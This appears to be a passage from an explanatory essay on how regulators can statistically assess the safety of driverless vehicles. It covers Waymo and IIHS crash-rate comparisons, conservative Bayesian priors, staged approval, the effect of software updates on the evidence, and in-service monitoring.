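A system much safer than people also needs fewer test miles than the 11 billion. If the regulator allows at most two deaths in about 580 million miles, a system with a death rate 80% below the human rate has an 87% chance of passing, while one that only matches human drivers has a 5% chance. But the regulator can't count on such a large advantage beforehand, and a system that is only slightly safer than people would probably fail.

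Fleets have also grown. In 2016, no known fleet had as many as 100 vehicles. Waymo (2026) reported just over 220 million driverless miles by the end of March 2026 and 271 million three months later. At that pace, Waymo would drive 275 million miles in about 16 months.

But Waymo drove those miles after release, so they don't refute the main conclusion. The public shared the road with the vehicles before the evidence existed. Kalra and Paddock expected this and recommended pilot studies in which developers, insurers, the government and consumers would share the liability. They also wanted regulation designed to change, with scheduled reviews of what has been learned from the pilots.

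### What driverless fleets have shown by late 2026

Waymo publishes mileage and crash comparisons for its driverless taxis in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The latest figures run to June 2026. Its percentages imply the crash counts below, and the intervals follow from those counts if the human rate is taken as exact:

| Crashes in 271.3 million miles | Waymo | Average human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
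|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | about 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | about 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | about 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The crash counts come from reports that the safety agency NHTSA requires of every operator, and they include crashes regardless of who was at fault. The human crash rates come from police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo weights these rates towards the parts of each city where its vehicles drive most, because driving downtown is more dangerous than average driving in the county.

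For injury crashes, Waymo also raises the human rate to account for the estimated 32% that people don't report to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. The other two comparisons aren't adjusted for underreporting, which probably makes them less favourable to Waymo.

The company chose this method and produced the figures, but it publishes the underlying data, and outsiders have reached similar results using a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) removed duplicates from the reports submitted to NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024, which left 977 incidents. Many were trivial, such as a parking gate touching a car. The researchers read the accounts and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police. Their answer was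 "yes" or "maybe" for 22% of the incidents that were real crashes on public roads with the automation engaged.

On this count, Waymo's driverless vehicles had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's crash rate was therefore 68% lower (ratio 0.32, 95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). For crashes with non-fatal injuries, the ratio was 0.19 (interval 0.11 to 0.32). The judgements are subjective, and the mileage still comes from Waymo, but the researchers did not have to estimate how many crashes went unreported.

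Part of the difference in injuries arises because nobody was inside the Waymo vehicle in 31 of the 64 crashes, so there were fewer people to hurt. This cannot explain the whole gap, because empty cars can still injure people outside them and their airbags still deploy. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president as saying that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

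Dividing the evidence by type of crash quickly leaves few crashes in each category. Teoh and colleagues counted three crashes with cyclists, which gives a ratio of 1.19 relative to human drivers. The interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69, so the vehicles could have been much better than people around cyclists or much worse. Waymo's own comparison covers five times the mileage and settles this for injuries. Its vehicles had nine injury crashes with cyclists, where human drivers would have had about 65.

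Waymo reports a 100% reduction in crashes with serious or fatal injuries in Atlanta, where it had driven 8.6 million miles. Average human drivers would have had about two such crashes over that distance. A fleet no safer than those drivers would have had none about 15% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence that Waymo's fleet is safer.

Waymo states that it has not yet driven enough to detect a difference in fatal crashes. In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on ordinary streets, which would be about six over the distance Waymo has driven. To show a lower rate at 95% confidence, Waymo could have had at most one fatal crash. *Data*, an Arizona news report on the company's record, describes one from September 2025, in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle, fell, and died after another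 car hit him and drove off. If the record includes a second fatal crash, Waymo cannot show a lower rate at that confidence level, even if its vehicles caused neither crash.

The data therefore show that Waymo's fleet as a whole has had fewer crashes with injuries, serious injuries or airbag deployments than average drivers in the same places. We can't make the same comparison for other fleets, because no other company publishes enough mileage data. Cruise, which General Motors owned, had 41 driverless crashes that Teoh and colleagues thought someone might report to the police, but outsiders can't calculate a crash rate without the mileage.

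Because mileage data are missing, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for every company that files reports with the mix for human drivers. If intersection crashes make up a smaller share for automated vehicles than for people, the vehicles are relatively good at intersections. This method can show where a system is relatively weak but not whether it is safe, because a fleet with ten times the human rate of every type of crash would have the same mix as human drivers.

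### Starting with partial confidence

Kalra and Paddock's calculation leaves out everything engineers know before road testing begins. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) aimed to use that knowledge without exaggerating it.

Bayesian methods start from a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and update it as results arrive. But an assessor rarely knows enough to justify a complete prior. Choosing one for convenience adds unintended assumptions, which can determine the result when the tests produce few or no failures.

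Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less. The assessor first sets a limit, here the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and an engineering goal well below it. Zhao and colleagues mention goals a hundred or a thousand times better than human driving. The assessor then states only the probability that the vehicle already meets the goal. Suppose this is 90% for a goal 100 times better than the limit.

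The assessor needs evidence for this number. Conventional verification of a simple safety subsystem could provide some, as could simulations without failures. The best starting point would be a record of what proportion of similar systems that passed the same checks later turned out to have no safety faults. The assessor should then lower that figure to allow for differences between those systems and this one.

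The next step is to find the worst prior that fits the stated 90%. In the worst case, vehicles in the good group only just meet the goal. If the tests produce no deaths, the worst case for the remaining 10% is a vehicle barely over the limit, because a terrible vehicle would soon crash, while one barely over the limit is the hardest to tell from a good one.

The last step is the update. A vehicle that just meets the goal would drive 69 million miles without a death about 99% of the time, and one barely over the limit about 47% of the time. After 69 million clean miles, the good group has a weight of 0.9 × 0.99, or 0.893, and the bad group 0.1 × 0.47, or 0.047. The probability that the vehicle is within the limit is then

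0.893 / (0.893 + 0.047) ≈ 95%

More generally, if θ is the prior confidence, ε the goal and p the limit, reaching 95% takes

ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

clean miles. This gives the following distances for the same limit:

| Prior confidence that the vehicle meets the goal | Clean miles to reach 95% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| Kalra and Paddock's calculation, with no prior | 275 million |

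The Bayesian figure is a probability about this vehicle, unlike Kalra and Paddock's 95%, so an assessor with only 10% prior confidence needs more miles than Kalra and Paddock calculated.

The reduction in test miles depends entirely on the prior. If the evidence justified a prior of 50% instead of 90%, the probability after 69 million clean miles would be 68%, and with a prior of 10% it would be 19%. The shorter test offers little protection against this mistake, because a vehicle right at the limit has a 47% chance of passing it, compared with 5% for the full 275 million miles. A manufacturer could cut the test by 75 million miles by submitting a persuasive document that raises the prior from 80% to 90%, so the regulator should judge the prior itself, before any results come in.

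A single death can also greatly increase the distance required. For rare failures, the method needs one more input, the lowest failure rate that is physically believable, which is above zero because even a perfect driver can have a tyre burst. Zhao and colleagues suggest 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile as an example. After one death, the worst case is that the good vehicles have this lowest rate. Such vehicles would almost never have caused the death, so it counts heavily against the tested vehicles being good ones, and the distance needed to reach 95% rises from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. If the assessor can defend a higher minimum of 10⁻¹¹, the distance is about 710 million miles. Kalra and Paddock's approach would need 435 million.

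An assessor who was 90% sure that a vehicle was nearly faultless should be much less sure after a death. The assessor therefore has to decide beforehand which deaths count. The death of the motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle would count in a comparison with all human crashes, but perhaps not in a claim about the system's own faults.

Zhao and colleagues warn that the worst case also depends on the question. With the same 90% prior and only one million clean miles, the worst case for the claim above puts every bad vehicle just over the limit, so the expected rate is only about 0.12 deaths per 100 million miles. But one million clean miles would not rule out bad vehicles that kill someone every million miles. If the bad vehicles were that dangerous, the expected rate would be about 3.9 deaths per 100 million miles, over three times the human rate. A regulator who wants to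 know how many people might die must work out the worst case for that question separately.

### Approving the next few million miles

A regulator can approve a system one stage at a time, instead of deciding at the start whether the system is safe for its whole life. Before each stage, it can ask how likely a fatal crash is during that stage and decide whether to approve it.

Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the system practically never causes a fatal crash, and knows nothing about the other 10%. The system has driven 10 million miles without one. For each distance there is a worst possible rate for the bad group, high enough to cause a crash soon but low enough to explain the clean record so far. Using that worst rate gives an upper limit:

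| Next stage | Chance of a fatal crash, at most | Same chance at the average human death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million miles | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| 10 million miles | 2.6% | 10% |
| 90 million miles | 7% | 63% |

By itself, a record of 10 million miles without a fatal crash would only show that the death rate is below about 30 per 100 million miles, or 27 times the human rate. The claim about the next 10 million miles is much easier to support because it covers a short distance and also relies on prior confidence. If that prior confidence were 50% instead of 90%, the chance of a fatal crash over those miles could be as high as 17%, which is higher than for human drivers.

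The comparison holds only if the fleet stops at the first fatal crash. The table shows only the chance of at least one fatal crash, and a bad system left on the road could cause several. So a staged approval needs written stopping conditions before the stage begins, including who can stop the fleet and how quickly.

Under a simple rule, each stage could cover as many miles as all the clean driving before it. The chance of a fatal crash in any one stage would then be at most 2.6%, however long the stage. After the first million miles, nine such stages would bring the total to over 500 million. A fleet of 100 vehicles, each driving 300 miles a day, would cover the first million in about five weeks.

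The first stage is the hardest to justify, because there is no clean record yet. The 90% prior allows up to a 10% chance of a fatal crash, however short the stage, which is a good reason to begin with trained drivers who can take over. When they do, testers have to use simulations to work out what the vehicle would have done alone, which complicates the record. Zhao and colleagues advise against basing safety decisions on the trend in takeovers. The trend may help a company plan its work, but takeovers could also fall because the drivers have grown more trusting or the routes easier.

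Companies have expanded faster than this rule would allow. According to Teoh and colleagues, Waymo's driverless mileage in San Francisco rose from 70,000 in 2022 to 13.5 million in 2024. The company already had experience in Phoenix, but an assessor would have to decide how much of that counts in another city.

In Waymo's latest figures, human drivers have over three times as many injury crashes per mile in its part of San Francisco as in Phoenix, at 6.71 and 1.95 per million miles. Waymo's rates are 0.67 and 0.56, which are 90% and 71% lower. This suggests that Waymo's crash rate has so far carried over between cities better than its percentage reduction. An assessor who assumed a 90% reduction everywhere would have been too optimistic about Phoenix. None of these five areas has much snow, so their data can't support a claim about driving in snow.

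### What an update does to the evidence

All of these calculations assume the system stays the same. Waymo's 271 million miles cover many software releases, which the company pools because dividing the miles would leave too few for each. Pooling is reasonable for judging the service to date, but it reveals little about the latest release. If a release doubled the rate of injury crashes, its first million miles would add about 0.7 extra crashes to a total of 183, which is too small an increase to notice.

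Retraining can change a system's behaviour in every situation, so a retrained system is statistically a new one. Its earlier record counts as evidence only if there is an argument that it fails no more often than before.

Full retesting avoids the need for that argument. The regulator draws new scenarios and repeats the approval test. For a failure limit of 1% and no failures allowed, this takes 299 tests, which a simulator could run overnight. Retesting is harder when the limit is strict, such as one failure in two million runs, or when a claim rests on road miles. A company that updates its software every month cannot drive 275 million miles between releases. Frequent retesting also gives bad releases more chances to pass by luck, just as repeated attempts at approval do.

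Regression tests take far fewer resources. Developers rerun the tests that exposed earlier faults on each new version, which is a good way to catch faults that have come back. But the results are a badly biased measure of safety, because the tests are selected by how the old version performed. The new version can't do better than the old one on tests the old one passed, or worse on tests it failed, and the developers have since trained the network on those failures.

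A fairer comparison runs both versions on the same new scenarios, drawn at random. Suppose the old version alone fails 20 of 10,000 scenarios and the new version alone fails five. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this favourable to the new one would occur only 0.2% of the time. Scenarios that both versions pass or both fail don't affect the comparison, so detecting a change can take far fewer tests than with two separate estimates. The five new failures still need investigating, because the update would make the vehicle less safe if the old version's 20 failures were scraped kerbs and the new version's five were collisions with pedestrians.

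Such results can support a "no worse than before" argument, so that part of the old version's record counts towards the new one. The simplest way to combine the two is to add up the doubts. If an assessor is 95% sure that the old version is within the limit and 90% sure that the new one is no worse, the combined doubt is at most 15%, so the new version has at least an 85% probability of being within the limit. Keeping that probability at 95% takes stronger evidence for both, for example 99% for the old version and 96% for the argument. With the 90% prior from earlier, reaching 99% for the old version would take 222 million clean miles, instead of the 69 million needed for 95%.

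The assessor also has to judge the argument in light of the old version's record. The better that record is, the harder it is to match, and the less obvious it is that the updated system performs as well.

Zhao and colleagues say the failure rate might stay roughly constant through updates if a simple, unchanged safety subsystem catches nearly all the learned driver's mistakes, since exactly how the learned driver behaves may then matter little. But they add that a retrained driver makes different mistakes, and the subsystem may be worse at catching the new ones. For a major update, such as a thoroughly retrained component or a new software architecture, they treat the failure rates before and after as two separate unknowns and ask the assessor what is known about how the two are related.

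A rule that allows each release to be up to 5% worse than the one before could allow the system to become 2.65 times as dangerous after 20 releases. Each version should therefore be compared with a fixed reference, such as the first version the regulator approved.

Road data can then check the argument, though how soon depends on the claim. At about 50 million miles every three months, and with the whole fleet on one release, a company of Waymo's size would need roughly the following:

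| Claim about the new release | Driving needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Its rate of serious-injury crashes is below the average human rate | 14 million miles without one | 4 weeks |
| Its rate of injury crashes is less than 1.5 times the old version's | 50 million miles | 3 months |
| Its rate of injury crashes is less than 1.2 times the old version's | 260 million miles | 16 months |
| Its rate of serious-injury crashes is no higher than the old version's | 270 million miles without one | 16 months |

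In the two middle rows, an unchanged system has about an 80% chance of success. In the last row, a release exactly as good as the old one would have only a 5% chance of completing 270 million miles without a serious-injury crash. A company with a very safe fleet can therefore quickly confirm that an update is still better than human drivers, but it needs much longer to learn whether the update is worse than the previous release, and by then it will have replaced the update several times.

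A new release should go to part of the fleet first, while the rest keeps the old one and drives the same streets in the same weather. Comparing the two groups removes most of the differences that complicate comparisons with human drivers. Counting events more common than injuries, such as hard braking or contact at walking speed, could give a first indication within days of how the two releases compare.

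### When the road contradicts the test

The new UN rules legally require in-service monitoring, but the data are most useful if the approval test produced a prediction that they can contradict. Suppose the test supported a claim of at most one collision in 10,000 cut-ins, and the fleet then meets 100,000 cut-ins. A system exactly at the limit would have ten collisions on average. Four or fewer collisions would confirm the claim, because a system at the limit would have so few only 3% of the time. Twenty or more would overturn it, since the chance of that is only 0.35%. If the count falls between 4 and 20, the regulator should keep monitoring, using a sequential method that allows for repeated looks at the data.

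To make this work, the company has to count cut-ins as well as collisions, and judge both by the test's criteria. If the test counted only collisions that a careful driver would have avoided, but the road data include all collisions, a good system will seem to perform worse than promised. Teoh and colleagues recommend compulsory mileage reports by month, place and mode of operation, and a standard way of recording damage and injuries. Reading thousands of accounts by hand, as they did, will not be practical as fleets grow.

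If the data do overturn the claim, the regulator needs to find out which part of the original evidence was wrong. The vehicle may meet dangerous cut-ins more often than the test assumed. In that case, the failure rate for each kind of cut-in will match the test, and only the weights need correcting. If the failure rates are higher than in the test, the simulator or the latest update is a more likely cause. Rear-end crashes deserve particular attention because they depend on how other drivers react to the vehicle, which is hard to simulate. Waymo's advantage is also smallest in these crashes. It had 88 rear-end crashes with injuries, against about 169 for human drivers. That is a reduction of 48%, compared with 96% at intersections. In the IIHS study, another car hit the Waymo vehicle from behind in most of the two-vehicle rear-end crashes.

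One event can overturn an approval without changing any estimated rate much. In 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which then dragged the pedestrian and probably made the injuries worse. According to Teoh and colleagues, this crash ended Cruise's programme, and the death of a pedestrian struck by an Uber test vehicle in 2018 ended Uber's. Tests that stop at the moment of impact don't show what a vehicle does next, so no number of passes in them would have been evidence about how the Cruise vehicle would behave after hitting someone.

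Companies can also act before anyone gets hurt. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its vehicles handle construction sites. According to *Data*, federal records showed no Waymo incidents related to freeway construction in Phoenix. The pause removed freeways from the operational design domain but did not affect the evidence for city streets. When freeway service returns, the earlier freeway miles will count as evidence for the repaired system only to the extent that Waymo can show the repair did no harm elsewhere.
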